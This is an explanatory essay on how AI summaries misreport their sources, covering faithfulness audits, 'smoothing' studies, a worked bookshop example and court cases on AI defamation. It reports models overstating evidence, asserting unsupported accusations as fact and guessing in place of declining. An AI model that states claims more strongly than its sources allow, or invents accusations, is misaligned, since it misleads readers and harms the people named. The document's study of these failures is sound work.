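To compare AI with people, the researchers used 100 full-length medical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions. The AI summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain them, but this figure is an odds ratio. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained such conclusions, about 68% of the AI summaries would have, a little over twice the share.

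The comparison has other limits. The experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might well have exaggerated more. The AI summaries came from ChatGPT models, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek, but not from Claude, which stayed closest to the abstracts. All these models are now well over a year old.

Newer models still overstate their evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues call the problem "smoothing" and measured it in the research reports of seven AI systems. For each conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A language model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. The shares of such conclusions varied across four sets of questions:

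| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

The true shares may be lower, because a person who rescored a sample agreed with only 62% of the model's scores of 3 or more. But some of the examples are clear. One report concluded that three techniques together would keep an AI model fast however large it became. Each technique had reduced costs in some setting, but none of the cited evidence tested all three at once. The report had a source for each part but none for its conclusion, which is the same kind of mistake as combining a law firm's page and a forum post into a case against Harbour Books.

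Smoothing can be at least partly fixed. The researchers gave two of the systems the full text of the documents they had cited and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Documents or instructions alone helped much less. These instructions worked better than a general request to avoid inaccuracies, perhaps because they were about the strength of evidence, though the models were also newer.

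### Checking a summary claim by claim

A summary can contain a dozen facts, so researchers split it into single claims and check each one against the cited pages, which is usually more useful than judging whether the whole summary is faithful. Xu and colleagues did this for Google's AI Overviews in March and April 2026. They ran 55,393 trending searches, of which 7,583 produced an overview. A language model then extracted 98,020 claims, rewriting each to make sense by itself, and compared them with the full text of the cited pages.

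| Result | Share of claims | Example from an overview |
|---|---|---|
| A page clearly supports the claim | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*. |
| The pages support it only loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. |
| No page mentions it | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS. |
| A page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon. (The page described a loop around it, without entering orbit.) |
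| The pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a director. (One page had 2023.) |

The last three rows add up to the study's headline figure of 11% unsupported, but they aren't equally bad. If pages give different dates for a film, the overview has still repeated one page's date and has only left out the disagreement.

People who rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts agreed with 98, so the labels seem reliable. The bigger problem is that the researchers did not collect the text of social media posts or videos, which many overviews cite. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5%. Weather pages also caused problems because the forecast had often changed by the time the researchers saved the page.

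This method also can't detect what a summary leaves out. An overview that accurately reported the accusation against Harbour Listings would get a perfect score even if it omitted the company's denial.

### Ten claims about a bookshop

A faithfulness score also isn't a truth score, even when the two numbers are the same. Suppose an AI summary about Harbour Books contains ten claims and links to three pages:

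| Claims | Does a linked page support them? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary facts, such as the shop's address | Yes | Yes |
| "It opened in 1987." | Yes, the newspaper article | No, it opened in 1978 |
| "It has step-free access." | No | Yes |
| "It is known for billing fraud." | No | No |

Eight of the ten claims are faithful and eight are true, so the summary scores 80% on both. One of the two false claims is the opening year, which the newspaper got wrong and the system repeated. The other is the accusation of fraud, which the system introduced by confusing two companies.

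The two scores can't reveal this. Three quite different summaries could all score 80% on both:

| | Faithful and true | Faithful but false | Unsupported but true | Unsupported and false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Summary B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Summary C | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Summary A is the one about the bookshop. In summary B, the summariser introduced both errors, so better sources wouldn't help. In summary C, both errors came from the sources, so a system that copied the sources perfectly would have repeated them. An audit needs to report all four numbers if people will use it to decide what to fix.

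The scores also give each claim the same weight. The owner of Harbour Books would probably accept several wrong opening years to have the last sentence removed.

### How often summaries depart from their sources

The EBU study is one of the largest international tests of AI answers about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked them to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20%. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations.

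Gemini raised the average a good deal, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, against 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier, and in the BBC's own results the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. This suggests improvement, although the BBC had used paid versions of some assistants in the first test.

The raters worked for the organisations whose reporting they were checking, so they were well placed to spot errors but may also have been strict. They didn't rate any answers written by people, so the study doesn't show whether a busy journalist would have done better.

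More recent audits have concentrated on Google's AI Overviews. The AI company Oumi analysed 4,326 searches for the *New York Times*. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that overviews were correct 85% of the time with Google's Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3. Meanwhile, the share of correct answers that people could not verify through the links rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying these figures gives the share of all answers that were both correct and verifiable:

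- Gemini 2: 85% × 63% = 54%
- Gemini 3: 91% × 44% = 40%

The overviews became both more accurate and harder to check. The study's standard was strict. The Miami Herald explains that an answer failed if the linked websites did not "completely support" it. Google says the study has "serious holes".

In the most recent audit, which covered health, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that 57% of the statements with a citation were supported by at least one cited page. Of all statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation. Overviews without citations were more common for high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, than for low-risk ones (18% against 6%). The researchers also used a language model to grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. When the physicians had listed a specific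 wrong or harmful claim to avoid, 22% of overviews contained it.

Accuracy in this audit was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the statements. A system can generate correct medical facts without finding them on the pages it cites, and it can faithfully repeat a page that is wrong or out of date.

It's also surprising that Agnoli and colleagues found so much less support than Xu and colleagues, who found support for 95% of health claims in the same product. The methods explain at least some of the gap:

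| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches, mostly a few words | Detailed health questions, 44 words on average |
| Unit | Single facts, about 13 per overview | Statements, about 7 per overview |
| Compared with | Every page the overview cited | The pages cited for that statement |

A longer statement has more parts that can lack support. Checking a statement against only the pages it cites is also stricter than checking it against every source page, because a fact from a newspaper fails if its link leads to a shop's website. That seems the right test of whether a link can be trusted. Checking every page is better for finding out whether the system made something up.

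The choice of unit matters just as much within a single study. Only 11% of the claims in Xu's audit lacked support, but 58% of the overviews contained at least one such claim. People can therefore use the same audit to praise or condemn AI Overviews, depending on which figure they quote.

### Whose name is on the mistake

When a summary misreports a source, the source's name may be the only one readers notice. In the best-known case, in December 2024, an Apple feature that condensed several iPhone notifications into one produced an alert under the BBC's name saying that the man accused of killing an American health insurance executive had shot himself. He hadn't, and the BBC had never reported that he had. The BBC complained, and Apple suspended the feature for news apps the following month.

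The notification misreported what the BBC had said but looked like the BBC's own statement. When a colleague misquotes the BBC over lunch, her listeners can see that she is not the BBC and may wonder whether she remembered correctly. Readers who see a notification with the BBC's logo have little reason to suspect that anyone else had a part in the wording.

The EBU report describes a less dramatic error of this kind. ChatGPT cited the BBC for the claim that police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared the man convicted of the crime. According to the BBC's article, the police had reopened it while his appeal was still under way. A BBC journalist thought the mistake was unfair enough to the police to have led to a complaint if the BBC had published it.

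Audiences hold news outlets partly responsible. In a 2025 BBC survey of about 2,000 people in the UK, quoted by Ponsford, 36% said that AI providers should ensure accuracy, 31% that the government or regulators should set and enforce rules, and 23% that news providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name. These answers are about duties, so they don't show whom people would blame for a particular error. On a separate question that came closer to this, 35% agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news, though they could also blame the AI provider.

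Errors in an AI summary may also make readers trust the source less. The EBU report cites BBC research in which 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. This is unfair to an outlet that reported the story correctly, which readers could often confirm by checking the original article. It would be reasonable if the outlet had made the mistake, or if readers couldn't tell who had.

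People's trust in a source also seems to affect their trust in an AI summary that cites it. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for AOP, a publishers' association. Trust in an AI answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the source it cited, about 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and about 10% when they completely distrusted it. Publishers have an interest in this result, and a correlation in a survey doesn't prove that the source's name causes the trust. If it does, an AI provider can use a newspaper's reputation to gain trust for a sentence the newspaper never printed.

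### Speaking or reporting

An AI summary can assert some claims and only report others, so readers have to judge each claim separately. They do this by checking whether the summary names a source for the claim, whether the source contains it, and whether the summary seems to present it as true.

The system reported the seven ordinary facts about Harbour Books faithfully. It also reported the opening year faithfully, provided the summary makes clear that the year comes from the newspaper. In that case, the newspaper is answerable for the mistake, and the provider is answerable at most for choosing that source. If the summary states the year as plain fact, with no visible source, the provider can't pass on the responsibility so easily.

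The claim about step-free access looks harmless because it's true, but no linked page supports it. If the shop's only entrance had steps, a customer in a wheelchair could complain only to the provider. The accusation of fraud is also unsupported, whatever link appears beside it, so the provider is responsible for that too. The provider can't defend the accusation by pointing out that eight other claims were faithful, just as a newspaper can't defend a libel by pointing to an accurate weather forecast on the same page.

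On the screen, all ten claims look much the same. To find out which ones are reports, the customer has to open the links and read the pages, which is the work the summary was supposed to save her.

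## How courts decide whose statement an AI summary is

If an AI summary says "Harbour Books is known for billing fraud", the shop's owner can't make every customer open the links. Nobody signs an AI summary as a lawyer signs a brief, so if she sues, the provider will probably reply that it only repeated what other websites say. People who spread libels used that defence long before search engines existed, and courts mostly rejected it.

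### Repeating a libel

In English-speaking countries, the *republication rule* generally makes someone who repeats a libel liable as if she had made it herself, even if she names the source. If a newspaper prints "A law firm says Harbour Books commits billing fraud" and the accusation is false, the bookshop can sue the newspaper as well as the firm, even if the newspaper quoted the firm word for word.

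The law judges those who repeat an accusation more harshly than most people do. Even a colleague who passes one on accurately may be liable if it is false. Libel does its damage by spreading, and victims could hardly stop it if everyone who repeated it could escape liability by naming their source.

One exception is the *fair report privilege*, which protects accurate reports of court hearings, parliamentary debates and other official proceedings. A newspaper can therefore report that a prosecutor accused Harbour Books of fraud, even if the prosecutor was wrong. Some American courts also recognise a privilege for *neutral reportage*, which dates from a 1977 federal appeals decision, but others have rejected it. It covers accurate, neutral reports of serious charges that a responsible and prominent organisation makes against a public figure. English law has a related defence for accurate and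 impartial accounts of a dispute, if publishing them is in the public interest. Businesses that merely carry other people's words, such as newsagents and libraries, are usually liable only if they knew or should have known about the libel.

None of the reporting exceptions would cover the sentence about Harbour Books, because they all require an accurate report.

### Protection for search engines and hosts

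Websites would struggle to operate under the republication rule, because they pass on millions of statements that nobody there has read. American law mostly exempts them. Under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a customer posts a false accusation against Harbour Books on a review site, Harbour Books can sue the customer but not the site. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this protection continues even after the victim complains, and other courts have followed it.

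Section 230 does not protect a service for information that it helped to create or develop. This makes it hard for a provider to defend an AI summary that accused Harbour Books of fraud, since no website had made that accusation. The provider could argue that its software only rearranges what it finds, but that argument is much stronger when the summary is faithful to its sources. In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that section 230 does not cover AI-generated text because it goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content. The Court decided the case without ruling on the point.

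The European Union's Digital Services Act gives hosts weaker protection. A company that stores users' content isn't liable for it until it learns that the content is illegal, and must then act quickly. Courts can still order the company to stop an infringement.

German courts apply similar ideas when someone asks for an order to stop a harmful statement. They distinguish a *direct disturber*, who caused the harm by their own conduct, from an *indirect disturber*, who contributed to harm that someone else caused. The country's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, had already ruled on two of Google's older features before the Munich court considered AI overviews:

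| What Google shows | Whose content it is | When Google has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Links and snippets (2018 ruling) | Other people's | After a specific complaint about an obvious violation |
| Autocomplete suggestions (2013 ruling) | Google's own suggestions | Usually after learning of a possible violation |
| AI overviews (Munich, 2026) | Google's own statements | At the latest after a complaint, even if the violation isn't obvious |

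### Google's own words

Two publishing companies, a parent and its subsidiary, brought the case that the Munich Regional Court I decided on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 26 O 869/26). When someone typed the name of the parent's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI overview that followed began with "Yes" and confirmed the suspicion.

Google argued that it was at most an indirect disturber, because it had only displayed information from other websites. The court therefore had to decide whether Google had made the content its own. Judges assess this from the viewpoint of a reasonable average user, and the Federal Court of Justice has told them to be cautious in finding that a company has adopted someone else's words.

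The Munich judges concluded that the overview was Google's own statement. It had its own wording and structure, with an opening answer, a list of the supposed scam's features and advice about what to do. Google had chosen to offer the AI system, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Above all, the overview claimed that the publishers were connected with the dubious companies and constantly changed their names, and none of the linked pages contained either claim.

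The argument about wording seems weaker than the one about missing sources. Every paraphrase uses new words, and readers don't usually think that a librarian who summarises a book has adopted its opinions. But if a claim appears in none of the sources, it can't be attributed to anyone else.

The court also explained why the lenient rule for search results didn't apply. A search engine can't investigate every page it lists, since it usually has no contact with the people who wrote them, but Google could compare its overview with the linked pages. People need search engines to find things online, but they can do without AI overviews because the ordinary links still work. Google said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence.

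The fact that people can do without AI overviews is a reason to expect Google to check them, but it doesn't show whose statements they are. A court can impose heavier duties on a convenience than on something people need.

### Links and cautious readers

Google's best argument was that a sensible user sees the links and understands that the text summarises other people's pages. Its lawyers added at the hearing that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly.

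LG München I gave two main replies. First, the overview did more than summarise other people's pages, since the false connection between the companies came from none of them. Second, a speaker isn't excused because the audience could have discovered the error. German courts had already applied this principle to newspaper front pages. If a headline makes a complete claim, the publisher is liable for it even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The overview also made a complete claim, and nothing in its text suggested that it might be unreliable.

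The judges also noted that Google promoted overviews as useful, but that overviews would be much less useful if everyone knew they had to check every link.

### A wrong with nobody to sue

The court worried that treating overviews like ordinary search results could leave victims with no effective remedy. The publishers couldn't sue the law firm, which had never mentioned them. Google would have to act only if the violation was obvious at first glance, and a mix-up between companies usually isn't.

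Google illustrated the problem when it argued in its defence that the publishers' complaint hadn't revealed an obvious violation, because Google couldn't know whether the publishers had any connection with the dubious companies. The court avoided the gap by attributing the statement to Google. This result is close to what philosophers call proxy assertion, although the court never asked whether the software could assert anything.

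The judges left open whether a provider must check an overview before anyone complains, so a provider that corrects its first mistake promptly could still argue that it had no earlier duty. They said one might consider requiring a check only after a complaint, but the publishers had complained twice. Google replied to their first complaint, a letter and an email, that it couldn't process complaints at that address and referred them to an online form. They filled in the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

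### How far the Munich ruling goes

Some of the claims in the case did have a source. The overview also stated that the parent company kept demanding money from customers who had already paid, and that it failed to unlock digital content they had bought. Google pointed to customer reviews containing similar complaints. The court replied that reviews by unknown users don't prove that something is true, and that Google had to show that such damaging factual claims were true. It also found that Google had adopted these claims by wording them differently from the reviews. This suggests that a provider could be liable even for a fairly faithful paraphrase of someone else's false accusation.

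The publishers lost on two points. They hadn't shown that it was false to say they worked with a particular debt collector, and the court didn't consider that claim damaging enough to make Google prove it was true. Another claim they complained about wasn't in either overview, though readers might have inferred it.

The court classed "is known for dubious business practices" as an opinion, because calling a practice dubious involves a judgment. German law protects opinions strongly, but this one rested on a false connection between companies. An algorithm had also produced it, and it expressed no one's conviction, so the court gave little weight to Google's interest in expressing it. The court still accepted that Google could in principle rely on freedom of expression, so Security Management overstates the ruling when it reports that AI statements have no free speech protection under it.

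The ruling is a preliminary injunction, so the publishers had to make their case credible, partly through a sworn statement, but didn't have to prove it as in a full trial. They won an order to stop but no damages. Nieuws.nl's *Google gaat in beroep tegen Duitse AI-aansprakelijkheid* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google was appealing, and a Google spokesperson quoted by Security Management called the decision "not yet final". No ruling on the appeal appears to have been published. Injunction cases can't reach the Federal Court of Justice under German procedure, so that court could settle the question only in a full lawsuit.

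### Cheaper perfumes in Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, another German court described the same product very differently. In LG Berlin II (2026), case 52 O 62/26 eV, a perfume company claimed that Google's AI overviews and its chatbot-like "AI Mode" infringed its trademarks by naming cheap imitations of its perfumes when users asked for them. The court refused an injunction.

Under EU law, a company infringes a trademark only if the company itself uses the mark in its own commercial communication and controls that use. The Berlin judges thought Google did neither. In their view, a reasonably attentive user doesn't expect Google to create its own content and sees the overview as a new format for search results. They relied on the links, the snippets and the position of the overview above the ordinary results. They also found that Google had no decisive influence over the text,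 because it depended on what other websites had published.

Differences between the legal tests explain some of the apparent conflict. A company can make a statement about a perfume without using the perfume's name to promote its own business. The facts also differed. Sellers of imitations do compare their products with famous perfumes, so the Berlin overviews seem to have repeated something on the linked pages.

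But the two courts also disagreed about matters that have little to do with trademarks. The Munich judges held Google responsible because it alone could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin judges thought it didn't steer the result. They also had different views of how the average reader understands an overview. The Berlin view may well be more accurate, but it wouldn't have helped Google in Munich, because a reader who thinks an overview summarises other websites will still believe, falsely, that those websites accused the publisher of dubious practices.

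### A reader who knew better

American courts have mostly dealt with questions other than whose statement an AI summary is. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim in May 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts that a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it generated the false claim that the host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Riehl knew that ChatGPT could produce false information, had seen its warnings, and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the system's information. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented.

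The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact without checking it. It also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless. Walters argued that releasing a system known to make mistakes was negligent in itself. The court answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters hadn't shown what a careful company would have done differently, and he didn't challenge OpenAI's expert, who said OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors led the industry. He also admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

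The claim failed on several grounds, so the case doesn't show that a warning alone can defeat one. Eric Goldman's blog notes that if disclaimers alone were enough, there would be little point in bringing such cases. A newspaper could hardly escape liability by printing "Some of our articles may be false" on every page. Riehl also knew much more than most people who read a warning. A customer who has seen "AI can make mistakes" knows that some sentences are wrong, but has no particular reason to suspect the one about Harbour Books.

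### After two letters to the legal department

In July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's claim against Google (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). According to his complaint, Google's AI systems generated 22 false statements about him between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record. Google doesn't argue that the statements are true. For the purposes of its motion, it accepted that an AI output can be defamatory, and it did not invoke section 230. The judge wrote that the motion did not require "a deep dive into those novel issues".

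Google relied on *Walters*. The judge replied that the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, while Starbuck's case was only beginning. Nobody had yet established which warnings Google displayed, how prominent they were, or whether people who searched for Starbuck saw them. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a recipient believed the statement.

Because the parties treated Starbuck as a public figure, he will have to prove *actual malice*, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When the defendant is a company, the people responsible for the publication must have had that knowledge. This is hard to apply to a sentence nobody read before it appeared. Starbuck responds that he sent letters to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August, before the first of the 22 statements on 14 August. The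 judge hadn't seen the letters but thought they might have identified the false claims and reached the people who could stop those claims.

Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had "admitted" that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users and was deliberately designed to harm people like him. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe the system about this while calling it unreliable about everything else. The objection is a good one, because a language model can easily make up the size of its own audience. But at this stage the judge only had to ask whether the allegation could possibly be true, and left the rest for later.

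### The solar company's cancelled contracts

*Wolf River Electric v. Google* is closer to the Harbour Books case. Late in 2024, the Minnesota solar company's sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The attorney general had never sued the company. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, the company's complaint alleges that none of the pages linked in Google's AI overview reported such a lawsuit.

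If these allegations are true, Wolf River, unlike Walters, had readers who believed the claim and acted on it, and suffered a loss that it put at $24.7 million for 2024 alone. But by January 2026, the courts had decided only where the case belonged. Google had moved it to federal court, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that a federal judge found Google had asked too late. The case therefore returns to the Minnesota state courts, with the main questions unanswered.

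### A chatbot's promise about fares

Sometimes it is clear who is speaking. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered an answer from a chatbot on the airline's own website. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterward. The airline didn't allow this, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule.

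Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and rejected the idea. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Air Canada had to take reasonable care that everything there was accurate. The chatbot had linked to the correct page, but Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another. He won about C$812, including interest and fees.

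The decision doesn't bind other courts. It also involved a company's information about its own prices, so there was no outside source to blame. A search engine that summarises a law firm's page has a better argument that it is only reporting what the page says, if its summary is accurate.

### Three questions for Harbour Books

The cases look more contradictory than they are because they answer different questions:

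| Case | Whose statement is it? | Would readers take it as fact? | What fault is required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Google's | Yes | None, for an order to stop |
| Berlin | Not Google's, in a trademark case | They see it as a summary of other sites | Not decided |
| *Walters* | Not a ground for the ruling | Not this reader | Negligence or actual malice, neither shown |
| *Starbuck* | Not decided | Left for later | Actual malice, possible on the facts alleged |
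| *Moffatt* | The airline's | Yes | Lack of reasonable care, shown |
| *Wolf River* | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |

Under the Munich reasoning, Harbour Books has a strong case that the accusation is the provider's own statement, because no linked page contains it. The German law firm SKW Schwarz explains that a provider is then liable, in principle, as if it had written the text itself. In the United States, the accusation's absence from the linked pages would make it hard for the provider to claim under section 230 that someone else supplied the information.

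The case would be less clear if the law firm really had accused Harbour Books and the summary had repeated this accurately. The bookshop could then sue the firm, which would close the gap that worried the Munich court. The provider would also have a better claim to protection under section 230. But the Munich court's treatment of the customer reviews suggests that a German court might still hold the provider liable, especially if the summary began with "Yes".

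Whether readers take the sentence as fact depends on the reader and the page. A customer who cancelled her order either believed it or thought it too risky to ignore. The provider would point to its general warning and to the link, but *Walters* would help the provider only if the customer had some specific reason for doubt, as Riehl did. A warning beside the sentence that the system may have confused two companies would be a much better defence than a general one at the bottom of the page, though a provider that knew enough to display such a warning could have left the sentence out.

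Fault is the hardest part, and it depends on what the owner wants from the court. Suppose the summary appears on 1 March. One customer cancels on 5 March, the owner complains on 10 March, and another customer cancels on 30 March, when the summary still contains the sentence.

Someone who asks a German court only to have a statement removed from an AI summary has to show that the statement is unlawful and could appear again, but not that anyone was careless. In a Munich case, that risk remained even after Google's overviews had changed, because its algorithms might have produced the old text again and Google hadn't formally promised that this wouldn't happen.

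To get money, she will usually have to show fault in both Germany and the United States. An American court would probably treat Harbour Books as a private business, which typically has to prove negligence. That is easier than proving actual malice, as Starbuck has to. For the order lost on 5 March, she would need evidence that a careful provider would have caught the mistake before anyone complained. She could argue that simply comparing the company names in the summary and on the linked page would have been enough. Fault is much easier to show for the order lost on 30 March, because by then the provider had known about the problem for twenty days.

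A warning may affect whether a company is at fault, as well as whether readers believe the statement. In *Walters*, the Georgia court counted OpenAI's warnings as evidence of care. Warnings can also suggest that the company knew its system made mistakes, but the court found that general knowledge insufficient to show fault. For Harbour Books, the owner's complaint would be far better evidence because it identifies the false sentence.

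### Software as a defective product

If proving fault is so difficult, the owner might prefer to argue that the AI system is a defective product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software, including AI systems. Someone harmed by a defective product has to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

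The directive won't help Harbour Books, however, because only individual people can claim compensation under it, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- the loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work

The list doesn't include damage to reputation or pure economic loss, such as lost orders. European data-protection law has a similar limit. It protects only natural persons, so the Munich court couldn't apply it to the publishers.

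The owner herself might have a claim if a doctor diagnosed a psychological injury caused by the accusation. She would have to show that the software was defective, and the provider would reply that her complaint was about information, which the directive's preamble says isn't a product. In a 2021 case under the older rules, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the mistake didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

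An AI system that generated the same advice would be harder to classify, because the system is a product even if the information isn't. The reader could argue that software that changes minutes to hours isn't working properly, and the directive covers skin injuries. Harbour Books would still have to rely on national laws on defamation and business reputation, which the directive leaves in place.

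## How accurate an AI system should be required to be

Courts usually consider a false statement after it has caused harm, but hospitals, regulators and search companies must decide in advance how often an AI system may be wrong, and whether to allow it more errors than a person, fewer, or the same number.

### The error rates people say they would accept

When a Copenhagen hospital began using an AI system to diagnose knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, the system got the first patient wrong. The project team became so sceptical that they surprised themselves. They then asked the radiology department how many mistakes it would tolerate (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023, *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*). On average, 44 staff members would accept errors in 11.3% of reports from human readers, but only 6.8% of those from AI.

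In an earlier test, the AI system had an error rate of 13%, about the same as human readers, who had erred on 10–14% of similar X-rays. That rate was close to what the staff would accept from people, but nearly twice what they would accept from AI.

This was an informal poll on people's phones, and everyone answered the question about humans first. The researchers excluded one outlier, who would have accepted a 30% error rate from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would narrow the gap from 4.5 points to about 3.3.

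Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found a similar gap for self-driving cars in three studies with 4,566 Americans. In the last study, from 2018, people said how safe a ride-sharing car would have to be before they would get in. On average, they wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. People also rated themselves well above average, and those who thought they drove more safely demanded more safety from the car. Telling people that most drivers overrate themselves lowered their opinion of their own driving and the standard they set for human drivers, but had no significant effect on the standard they set for self-driving cars.

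Requiring an AI system to be very accurate before it is used can lead to more deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that introducing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. But only 11% of people in the first study said they would ride in a car that was 10% safer. They were answering questions about an imaginary service, and people may behave differently with a real one.

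Both studies are early measurements, and the findings of other medical research are more complicated. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (2021), 64% of specialists wanted an AI system that screens for disease to outperform the average specialist, and 80% wanted the same of a system that only supports a specialist's diagnosis. The higher figure is odd, because a specialist can catch the support system's mistakes. In interviews for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (2024), Swedish women were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI. They thought it was human to make mistakes, and most saw little point in introducing a machine that made them too.

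In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* (2026), patients with an eye disease ranked whole packages of care that varied in error rate, speed, who made the decision and whether anyone checked it. The error rate and the second check mattered most to them, and whether a human or an AI system decided mattered little. Several patients nevertheless commented that nobody should use AI for this at all. People may set a stricter accuracy standard for AI when asked directly, but care much less about the difference between AI and humans when they have to give something up for it.

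There seems to be no comparable survey of how many errors people would accept from chatbots or AI summaries. The radiology figure can't be applied directly to summaries, because a summary makes many claims. If each claim had a 6.8% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about half of all ten-claim summaries would contain an error. To keep errors to 6.8% of summaries, the error rate for each claim would have to be about 0.7%.

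### What one accuracy figure hides

Even with a clear unit, an average doesn't show what a system does when it doesn't have the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this by asking models factual questions and letting them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

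Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that this rate is 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Suppose two systems each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Of the remaining 40, the first answers 59% wrongly, or about 24, and declines 16. The second answers 11% wrongly, or about 4, and declines 36. Both are 60% accurate, but someone who believes every answer will pick up more than five times as many false beliefs from the first.

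A low guessing rate isn't enough either, because a system could score perfectly on it by declining every question. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. The firm therefore also publishes a combined score that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise declining. If we simply subtract wrong answers from right ones, the two imaginary systems score 36 and 56.

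Developers can sometimes reduce guessing without giving up correct answers. Artificial Analysis reported a guessing rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the later GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

An average also hides whether a system is reliable on a particular question. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people but that some model had got wrong. The questions came in sets of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers calculated how often it would be right under stricter and stricter conditions:

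| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries | Right on all four tries at all four variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
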